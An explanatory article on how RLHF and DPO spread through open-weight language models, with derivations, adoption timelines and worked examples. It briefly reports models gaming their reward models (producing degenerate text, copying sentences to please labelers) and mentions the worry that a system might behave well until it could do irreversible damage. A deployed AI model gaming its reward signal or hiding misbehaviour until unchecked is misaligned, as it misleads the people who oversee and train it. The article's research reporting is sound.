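# How RLHF and DPO spread through open-weight language models, and what that predicts for safety methods

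## What preference tuning is and why it was invented

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), grew out of work that safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), followed in 2023. Both became standard steps in making open-weight chat models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further.

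The spread of RLHF is a useful case for people who want AI developers to adopt safety methods, because developers did adopt something that safety researchers had built. The lesson depends on why they adopted it. RLHF can make a model safer, but it also makes the model far more pleasant to use, so even a company that cares only about satisfied users has enough reason to adopt it. Many other safety methods don't offer companies a benefit like this.

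### From a base model to a chat model

A developer first trains a *base model*, which learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. A base model can continue a document plausibly, but it does not reliably do what a reader asks. Fortune (2022) reported that someone who asked GPT-3, the base model to which OpenAI was then selling access, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well get back more requests of the same kind, such as to explain climate change or the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction of what comes next on a web page, where such requests often appear in lists, but it is useless as an answer. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task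 the user wants to perform".

*Post-training* is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate those answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage when it made the assistant InstructGPT from GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

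After SFT the model will answer the moon-landing question, but its answers will vary in quality, and more imitation is a clumsy way to improve them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the imitation objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a slightly different choice of word. It also trains the model to reproduce weak examples along with good ones. People can also often recognize a good answer that they could not have written.

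So the developer collects comparisons. Suppose the model runs twice on the moon-landing prompt and produces these two answers. Answer A: "People flew to the Moon in a big rocket. Two of them walked on it, picked up some rocks and came home." Answer B: "The lunar module separated from the command module and made a powered descent to the Sea of Tranquility." Both are true, but a judge choosing for a six-year-old picks A. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together as a *preference pair*.

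OpenAI's labelers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking is quicker than judging pairs one by one, because a single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. To save money, OpenAI usually assigned each comparison to just one labeler, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A preference pair is thus a rather noisy record of one person's opinion. The last stage, preference tuning proper, trains the model on many thousands of these pairs.

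### The reward model

Human judgements are too expensive to use directly as the training signal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI experiment that used at most 60,000 human labels, while the language model wrote two million answers during training. RLHF therefore uses the pairs to train a *reward model* that can score answers without a human label. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for any answer to a given prompt.

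A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects this number to the judge's choice:

p(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives the rocket answer a score of 1.5 and the lunar-module answer 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a judge picks the rocket answer is about 73%. With equal scores it would be 50%, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log of the predicted probability of the judge's actual choice. Here the penalty is about 0.31 if the judge picked the rocket answer and about 1.31 if the judge picked the other one.

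*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds that one player beats the other. As with Elo, only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. The reward predicts what the judges would pick, and all its information about quality comes from them.

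### The objective, and what β does

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in most early RLHF, proximal policy optimization or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The quantity to maximize is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer that the model π generates. The *reference model* π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much π differs from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers that π generates, and it is zero when the two models are identical.

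The coefficient β sets how much reward an answer loses when training makes it more likely than it was under the reference model. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses β times the log of 10, which is 2.3. That comes to 0.23 points of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.07 at β = 0.03. (Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.) The smaller β is, the further training can move the model from where it started to raise the reward model's scores.

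Training a model to maximize the score without a penalty works badly. When Ziegler and colleagues tried this with a reward for cheerful text, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The reward model had been trained only on ordinary sentences, so its scores for anything else meant little. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the answers similar to the text the reward model was trained on, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

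*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the same preference pairs. It uses a simple loss function and needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, not language models, without showing them the true score. People watched two clips, each a second or two long, and said which looked better. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices and used it to train the agents. Contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time was enough for most tasks. In the showcase example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 human judgements, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*. Earlier researchers had also trained agents on human ratings,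 but on much simpler problems.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models two years later, with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It worked well for simple matters of style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. But the models tuned to summarize became what the researchers called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers even preferred these summaries to ones that humans had written. The researchers suspected that some labelers had been checking mainly for copied text, because this is a fast way to confirm that a summary is accurate, and had thereby trained the model to copy.

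A bug in the same project also showed that RLHF pushes a model towards whatever the reward favors, desirable or not. A code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty, so the model stayed fluent but learned to produce the text the labelers liked least. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and by the time the researchers woke up, the model was producing only that.

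Stiennon and colleagues improved on the earlier summarization result in 2020, mostly by collecting the data more carefully. They sent out comparisons in large batches, wrote detailed instructions and kept checking the labelers' choices against their own. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter tuned model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation.

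In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, whose answers people clearly preferred to GPT-3's, the default model in its paid service. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) called this the first application of the company's alignment research to its product. The versions customers received were trained on the same human feedback as the models in the paper, but by a slightly different method. That April, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a similar assistant at Anthropic, a rival AI company, which retrained it weekly on fresh human feedback. OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT, released later that year, in the same way as InstructGPT, with small changes to the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative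 replies.

### Why safety researchers built it

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues worried that people cannot write down what they want. A designer who wants a robot to scramble an egg has to express the goal as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a capable learner will satisfy the formula whether or not it scrambles the egg. The paper linked this difficulty to concerns about misalignment, a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and offered learning from comparisons as a step towards correcting it.

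In a fuller account in 2023, Christiano wrote that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have humans evaluate its actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected basic versions of this to fail eventually, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well until it could do irreversible damage. He was mainly interested in remedies, such as having AI systems help the human judges. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in the deeper problems. He wanted a working basic version that the harder research could build on. He also warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, because he thought research counted only if it addressed an important failure. Other safety researchers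 replied that the work had done more harm than good by making AI more profitable.

Earlier papers support Christiano's account, though hindsight may have shaped it, since he wrote it after ChatGPT's success and partly in reply to critics. Stiennon and colleagues said in 2020 that they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misalignment. Ziegler and colleagues had argued in 2019 that the work mattered for both capability and safety, so they saw that the method was useful well before there was a product.

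The InstructGPT team used the term *alignment tax* (also *safety tax*) for what a developer gives up by aligning a model, and warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". Their first RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, but mixing some of the original pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning reversed most of this decline. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model also took little compute, at 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

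Preference tuning can be inexpensive and please users without making a model safe. While training InstructGPT, the team prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a request might be harmful, and left refusals for later work. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more toxic output than GPT-3 did. A developer can therefore run the whole procedure without asking the judges to consider harm.

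### Why every developer has to repeat the work

*Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post on the 2017 paper, argued that safety research should be open and collaborative so that developers everywhere would adopt the best practices. Publishing a method makes adoption possible but doesn't ensure it, and for open-weight models the gap between publication and adoption is considerable.

An open-weight release contains the trained parameters, a description of the network, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and a licence. A model card or technical report usually explains, in varying detail, how the developer trained the model. Many developers publish both a base model and a chat model. A release may also include some, all or none of the preference pairs, the reward model and the training code.

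Someone who downloads a tuned chat model therefore gets the results of preference tuning but not necessarily the means to repeat it. A developer who trains a new base model has to tune it separately, because until then it may respond to one request by writing three more. When OpenAI changed its default in January 2022, every customer on that default immediately received a model trained on human feedback. No one can make that change for all open-weight models at once. Each developer has to decide that preference tuning is worth the money and staff, find or buy the comparisons, and get the training to run. If the developer reports what it did, the model's release date shows when the method arrived there.

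## How long each method took to reach open models

OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022. Sixteen months later, in July 2023, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight chat model of up to 70 billion parameters trained with RLHF. DPO reached open models faster. *Direct Preference Optimization* appeared in May 2023, and by October Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models, had used the method to train Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. A month later, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model also trained with DPO.

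The table below lists these *adoption lags*, the times between a method's publication and its first use in a given class of open-weight releases. It also includes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. Each lag is an upper limit, because earlier uses may have gone undocumented or unnoticed.

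| Method and paper | Earliest documented open-weight release | Earliest at about 70 billion parameters or more | Large company that trains its own base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO (InstructGPT, March 2022) | StableVicuna, April 2023: 13 months | Llama 2-Chat, July 2023: 16 months | Meta, Llama 2-Chat, July 2023: 16 months |
| DPO (May 2023) | Zephyr, October 2023: 5 months | Tülu 2, November 2023: 6 months | Alibaba, Qwen1.5, February 2024: 9 months |
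| GRPO (DeepSeekMath, February 2024) | DeepSeekMath-RL, February 2024: none | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024: 3 months | Alibaba, Qwen2.5, September 2024: 7 months |

The lag in the RLHF row depends on the starting point. The lag to Llama 2-Chat is almost four years if counted from OpenAI's 2019 experiments with GPT-2. InstructGPT is the better starting point here because it was the general-purpose assistant that open developers later wanted to match.

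### The months of imitation

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and most of the open models that followed imitated its answers but did not use its training method. *Vicuna* (2023) is typical. The research group LMSYS made it by fine-tuning LLaMA, the base model Meta had released in February 2023, on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to a site called ShareGPT. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. Using GPT-4 as the judge, LMSYS rated Vicuna at more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

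Vicuna's developers used plain supervised fine-tuning, but they trained it on conversations from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Some of the effect of preference tuning therefore reached open models before their developers had run the method themselves. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) called this approach distillation, since a smaller student model learns from a stronger teacher's output. They noted that distilled models still fell short of their teachers, and that users complained about answers that didn't match what they had asked for.

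Nathan Lambert worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2. In *Lecture 6*, a 2026 lecture on DPO, he recalls that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open versions of the RLHF pipeline, and most models described as aligned had only been through SFT.

The comparison that Tunstall and colleagues published that October matches what he remembers. It included ten entries for open chat models other than Zephyr, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and labelled seven of them as SFT only. The other three were Llama 2-Chat and two sizes of Xwin-LM, whose developers had used PPO. But the researchers chose these models to compare with Zephyr on benchmarks, so seven in ten is not an estimate for open models in general.

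The labels for training methods are themselves uncertain. The Zephyr paper (Tunstall and colleagues) put WizardLM, a 70-billion-parameter model, in the SFT group. A month later, *Camels in a Changing Climate*, the Tülu 2 paper (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), listed it among models with some reinforcement learning component. For Mistral's first Instruct model, the Zephyr paper has a dash for the training method in one table and SFT in another. Since specialists disagreed even at the time, later reconstructions of how models were trained deserve some caution.

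### Early attempts at PPO

A few groups tried the full RLHF pipeline in spring 2023. Stability AI presented StableVicuna as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. Its team started from Vicuna, ran another round of SFT, trained a reward model on public preference data and applied PPO. The company wrote that most open developers had stopped after SFT because RLHF was so complex. The announcement is undated, but the *StableVicuna* entry in the European Open Source AI Index gives the date as April 2023 and lists the algorithm as PPO.

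StableVicuna may not have been first. The model card for ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese and English chat model that THUDM released in March 2023, lists RLHF among its training methods. But the card doesn't name the algorithm or describe the preference data, and THUDM edited it after the release, since it now advertises the model's successor. The group's RLHF work wasn't properly documented until April 2024, 13 months after the release, when *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) described the full pipeline behind the ChatGLM service. If the card is right about the 6-billion-parameter model, the lag for RLHF falls from 13 months to 12.

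Llama 2-Chat was a much larger undertaking. Meta refined it over several rounds, using PPO and *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes several answers and trains on those that the reward model scores highest. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the work as several months of research that needed significant computing and annotation. It argues that existing open models could match closed ones as base models but could not replace products such as ChatGPT, because their makers had tuned these products heavily on human preferences and had seldom explained how.

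### Waiting for a base model

StableVicuna and Llama 2-Chat came late partly because there was no base model worth tuning until LLaMA's release in February 2023. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and a university group could afford to tune the smaller ones. Vicuna, for example, cost $300 to train. StableVicuna came out two months after LLaMA, and Llama 2-Chat five months after. DPO's lags of five and six months look no shorter than these.

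This adjustment can go too far, because BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was already available in 2022. Touvron and colleagues group it with LLaMA and Falcon as public models that matched closed competitors such as GPT-3. A group with enough hardware could therefore have tried RLHF on an open model before LLaMA existed, although tuning one that large would have been expensive. Meta built its own base models, so it didn't have to wait for anyone to release one. The 16-month figure is still correct, but it reflects both the difficulty of RLHF and the shortage of good open models to apply it to, so we can't credit DPO's simpler algorithm with the whole difference between 16 months and six.

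### How DPO spread

DPO needs only a few lines of code, and good base models were already available when it arrived in May 2023, but the first well-known chat model trained with it didn't appear until October. Lambert says that people needed until about the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings. One of those settings was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Zephyr and Tülu 2 both used 5 × 10⁻⁷. *RLHF progress*, Lambert's Interconnects newsletter post about the Tülu 2 release, contrasts this with a common default of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 600 times larger.

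Scaling DPO to 70 billion parameters took little further work. Ivison and colleagues copied Zephyr's settings and reported the first stable use of DPO at that scale. They called the result the largest DPO-trained model to date. Even so, Lambert wrote that the community had taken longer than expected to reach that scale. He had not heard of any company training a commercial API model with DPO, and knew of at least one that had tried DPO and decided against it.

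Larger developers soon adopted DPO for open models. Mistral AI, a French start-up, used it for Mixtral Instruct in December 2023, seven months after the paper. Alibaba used it for Qwen1.5 in February 2024, and Meta for Llama 3 that April. Both Alibaba and Meta still used PPO alongside DPO.

The two methods differ more in what happened after their first use. PPO reached an open chat model in April 2023 but remained rare among the academic and community groups that tune other people's base models. When Lambert's group released a set of PPO-trained models in 2024, he described them in Interconnects as the first decent ones near the state of the art in quite a while, "since maybe Stable Vicuna last April". Xwin-LM had scored well in the meantime, but its developers published few details. DPO's first successes "opened the floodgates" of research on post-training, as Lambert puts it in his lecture.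 The table doesn't show this difference because it records only the first model in each class, not how many groups later adopted the method.

### GRPO as a comparison

GRPO reached an open model as soon as it was published. The method has a model write several answers to the same question and rewards each one according to how it compares with the group's average. DeepSeek described it in the DeepSeekMath paper in February 2024 and released a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with it at the same time. That May, DeepSeek used GRPO again for the chat version of DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion parameters. Many people first heard of the method in January 2025, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that drew worldwide attention.

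GRPO's lag was zero because DeepSeek, which invented the method, published its own weights. OpenAI kept InstructGPT's weights to itself, so someone else had to rebuild the pipeline before open models could use RLHF. It is fairer to compare how long it took for a large company other than the inventor to use each method in an open model, which was 16 months for RLHF, nine for DPO and seven for GRPO. The times have become shorter, but three cases are too few to establish a trend, and GRPO is a modification of PPO, which large developers already knew how to run by 2024.

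### What developers use now

By 2026, a typical post-training recipe has more stages than InstructGPT's. The main addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's output, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or by running code against tests. RLVR needs no preference pairs, so it is not preference tuning, even when it uses the same algorithms.

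Apertus 1.5, from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is a recent and unusually well-documented example. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training it first with SFT and then with RLVR on about 349,000 samples, including 100,000 in mathematics, 80,000 in instruction following and about 37,000 in programming. DPO followed, to improve qualities that a program can't easily check, such as honesty and helpfulness. The smaller of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, then went through a short final stage in which another language model critiqued its answers using the project's published charter of values.

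In 2023, Zephyr's DPO used a fixed set of answers that other models had written in advance. Apertus uses *online* DPO, in which the model being trained writes new answers to each batch of prompts and a judge model picks the best and the worst. The 8-billion-parameter version wrote 12 answers per prompt. Online DPO on its own made the 70-billion-parameter version give short, brittle responses, so the team trained that model on fixed pairs first. Online DPO takes more compute because it brings back the sampling during training that the original DPO had removed. Zephyr's DPO runs took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, while the online stage for the larger Apertus model ran for up to 12 hours on 144 nodes, each a computer with several GPUs.

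Lambert's lecture lists several other open models from the second half of 2025 that used some form of DPO:

- Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (July) and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 (November) applied it after SFT, to examples that included the model's written reasoning.
- Liquid AI's LFM2 (November) used a version that corrects for the length of answers, followed by RLVR.
- Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (December) combined it with a related loss function in a single stage, using answers that a reward model had scored.

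These examples show that DPO is still in use, but they probably overstate its share among the strongest models. Their recipes are easy to list because Olmo and Apertus are research projects that publish nearly everything about their training. Lambert says DPO rarely comes up at the frontier, despite being simple and having worked for so many models, because it leads to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model", and most large laboratories have enough engineers to run methods that can produce better ones. DPO on a fixed dataset can learn only from the answers in that dataset, while reinforcement learning generates new answers throughout training.

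Lambert presents this as a hypothesis and gives no experiment for it in the lecture, but it carries some weight because he helped build several of the best-known DPO models. A developer that drops DPO may well keep preference tuning. DeepSeek's R1 recipe, for example, is better known for mathematics and code, but the R1 paper describes a last round of reinforcement learning that combines automatic checks with reward models trained on preference pairs.

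### Counting preference-tuned models

First-use dates don't show how common preference tuning is among open models. Hugging Face would be the obvious place to count. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on all 1.86 million models there for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, but they studied how models descend from one another and did not count training methods. The platform's records include details such as a model's licence, task, language and parent model, but have no dedicated field for preference tuning, although developers can add their own tags.

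A count of tags would also include the same training many times. Laufer and colleagues examined the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, in which the original model had 146 descendants. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned and 13 were quantized copies, which store the same parameters at lower precision. Each such copy of a preference-tuned model would add one to the count without any new preference tuning.

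Reading the documentation would be more reliable where it exists. Laufer and colleagues found a model card for only 67% of the models, which leaves about 600,000 without one. Half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words, and cards tended to get shorter and more standardized as developers built new models from older ones.

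## From reinforcement learning to a single loss function: how DPO simplified RLHF

DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF by minimizing a single loss function over stored preference pairs. This saves developers work that PPO requires at every step.

### One step of PPO

PPO normally needs four models at once. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists them as the *actor*, which is the language model being trained; the reference model; the reward model; and the *critic*, which estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will eventually receive. Training changes only the actor and the critic.

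Take the earlier request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One step of PPO goes as follows, in the version that Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*:

1. The actor writes an answer to each prompt in a batch of 64. For the moon-landing prompt, suppose it writes the answer about the big rocket.
2. The reward model reads the finished answer and gives it a score, say 1.5.
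3. The training program subtracts the penalty for drift. It compares the log-probability of each token under the actor and under the reference model. If these differences add up to 2 over the whole answer and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 and the answer earns 1.3 in total. Each token carries its own share of the penalty, but the score of 1.5 arrives only at the last token.
4. The program works out an *advantage* for every token, which is the reward still to come minus what the critic expected at that point. If the critic expected 1.0 before the first token, that token's advantage is 0.3.
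5. The program makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO limits how far a single update can go. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its value when the actor wrote the answer, moving it further in the same direction brings no more credit. The program also trains the critic to predict the rewards that the answers really earned.

The critic is needed because a reward means little until it is compared with what other answers to the same prompt earn. If most answers to an easy prompt earn 2, an answer that earns 1.3 is poor, and training should make the actor less likely to give it.

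PPO's four models take a lot of memory. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 18 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 for a frozen one. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, PPO needs about 280 gigabytes to hold them and their training state. DPO keeps only the model in training and the reference model, which take about 140 gigabytes, not much more than supervised fine-tuning. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reduced PPO's memory use by loading one full model and representing the other three as small sets of add-on weights.

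PPO is also slow, though how the time is divided among its parts depends on the implementation. Ivison and colleagues spent more than 95% of their training time generating answers. In the set-up that *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes, a typical step took 582 seconds, and about a third of that went to the critic, with 151 seconds for training it and 38 for computing its estimates.

### What goes wrong with PPO

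The actor changes at every step, and if the critic doesn't learn fast enough to keep up, the advantages are wrong. Ivison and colleagues had this problem when they tried to save time by having the actor answer 512 prompts at once and then making several updates from those answers. Training was badly unstable until they recomputed the critic's estimates before each update. The larger batches then made training five times as fast, but the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

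Practitioners don't agree on how to keep PPO stable. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* attributes other teams' reported instability to large swings in the reward model's scores, and describes how to reduce it by rescaling the scores with a moving average. Ivison and colleagues did not rescale the scores and had no trouble with stability. They also compared their code with four other open implementations of PPO and found that all five matched on only one of the eight details checked.

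These details can decide whether PPO helps at all. Xu, Fu and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested several of them in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), using a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's open model for programming. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS programming benchmark within five attempts. A basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64 cut this to 18.0%. Putting the advantages on a common scale within each batch brought it back to 38.1%, and a larger batch then raised it to 42.3%. When the researchers also let the reference model slowly follow the actor instead of keeping it frozen, the figure rose to 44.4%.

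A stable run can still go on for too long, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Ivison and colleagues trained their best model for three passes through the prompts instead of one. Its results on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, improved throughout, so a developer who looked only at that test would have trained for too long. But its results on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions such as a minimum length, were best after half a pass, and its accuracy on grade-school math problems peaked after one. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, so it isn't surprising that the results GPT-4 judged kept improving.

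### Deriving DPO in four steps

DPO rests on the fact that the objective of RLHF has an exact solution, which links each reward function to the best possible policy for it. (A policy is the language model seen as a rule for choosing answers.)

**Step 1: find the best policy.** Lambert starts his derivation by rearranging the objective. Maximizing the reward minus the penalty is the same as minimizing the average, over the policy's own answers, of

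log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) ) ]

The denominator is the reference model's probability of the answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. If these products added up to 1 over all possible answers, the whole expression would be a KL divergence, which is smallest when the two distributions are identical. They don't add up to 1, so we divide them by their sum, Z(x). This sum doesn't depend on the policy, so dividing by it doesn't change which policy is best. The best policy is therefore

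π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose the model could give only two answers about the moon landing, each 50% likely at first, and the reward model scored them 1.5 and 0.5. With β = 1, the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives the first answer about 22,000 (e^10) times as often as the second.

This formula is impractical to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write, which is infeasible to compute.

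**Step 2: write the reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β · log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

If we know the best policy for some reward, we can calculate the reward from it. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. This is why *Direct Preference Optimization* is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

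**Step 3: substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula.** That formula predicts a judge's choice from the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and it disappears when we subtract one from the other. Writing y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, we get

p(y_c beats y_r) = σ( β · log [ π*(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β · log [ π*(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

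Everything left in this formula is easy to compute, since a language model can report the probability of any given text.

**Step 4: turn it into a loss.** Replace π* with the model in training, π, and penalize it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −log σ( β · log [ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β · log [ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the language model's own probabilities in place of the reward model's scores. Minimizing it fits a reward function to the judges' choices, and the resulting language model is already the best policy for that reward function. *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves, under mild assumptions, that for any reward function, there is one that can be written using a language model's probabilities, predicts the same choices and has the same best policy.

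### A worked example

An answer's *log-ratio* is the logarithm of π/π_ref. It starts at zero because the model and the reference model are identical when training begins. The *margin* is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. The table follows one pair of answers with β = 0.1.

| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
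|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Chosen answer rises, rejected falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Both answers fall | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |

In the second row, the chosen answer is now about seven times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one is about a twentieth as likely. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, so the margin is 0.5. The model now gives the judge's choice a probability of σ(0.5), or about 62%, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474.

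The gradient weight in the last column determines how much each pair changes the model. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the wrong ranking. This probability is 50% at the start of training. It approaches 100% for pairs the model confidently ranks wrong and zero for pairs it confidently ranks right, so training concentrates on the pairs it gets wrong. Without the weight, training would push just as hard against a rejected answer that had already become extremely unlikely. In the experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

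The third row has the same margin, loss and gradient weight as the second. But the chosen answer's log-ratio is now −1, so the model has become less than half as likely to give the answer that the judge preferred. The rejected answer's log-ratio is even lower, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. This may be harmless if those answers are as good as the chosen one, for example if they are paraphrases of it. If they are much worse, the paper calls the displacement catastrophic.

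To see how easily this happens, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train three small models on one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The probability of the preferred word dropped in every run, by between 21 and 96 percentage points. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that rose most included "No" and "Never".

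The explanation is roughly that a model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Training on a pair favours words whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and the subtraction removes much of it. The resulting vector may have little to do with refusing or disagreeing, and can even point towards "Yes".

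Something similar can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers to every request, marked refusals as better than non-refusals, and trained on these pairs with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training was aimed only at refusal, so the drop didn't come from trying to make the models more helpful. The models were already fairly safe, and for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, so training one against the other reduced the probability of both.

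The researchers prevented the drop in refusals by removing pairs whose two answers were too similar. They devised a similarity score based on the model's internal representations of the answers and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. This worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

The models were small, and the data had unusually many near-duplicates. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many general-purpose chat models, so displacement is probably often harmless there. But a developer who tries to make an already cautious model safer, using training pairs generated by that model, will end up with similar near-duplicates.

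Xu and colleagues found a related pattern in a different dataset, SafeRLHF, whose pairs are labeled separately for safety and helpfulness. A model trained with DPO on all the pairs gave safe answers 71.8% of the time. Removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised this to 80.8%, and also removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. But the second removal sharply lowered the model's helpfulness score, because the pairs with two safe answers had taught it to be helpful.

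### Variants of the loss

Researchers soon proposed many changes to DPO's loss. Four of the best known are:

- IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error around a target gap between the two log-ratios, to reduce overfitting.
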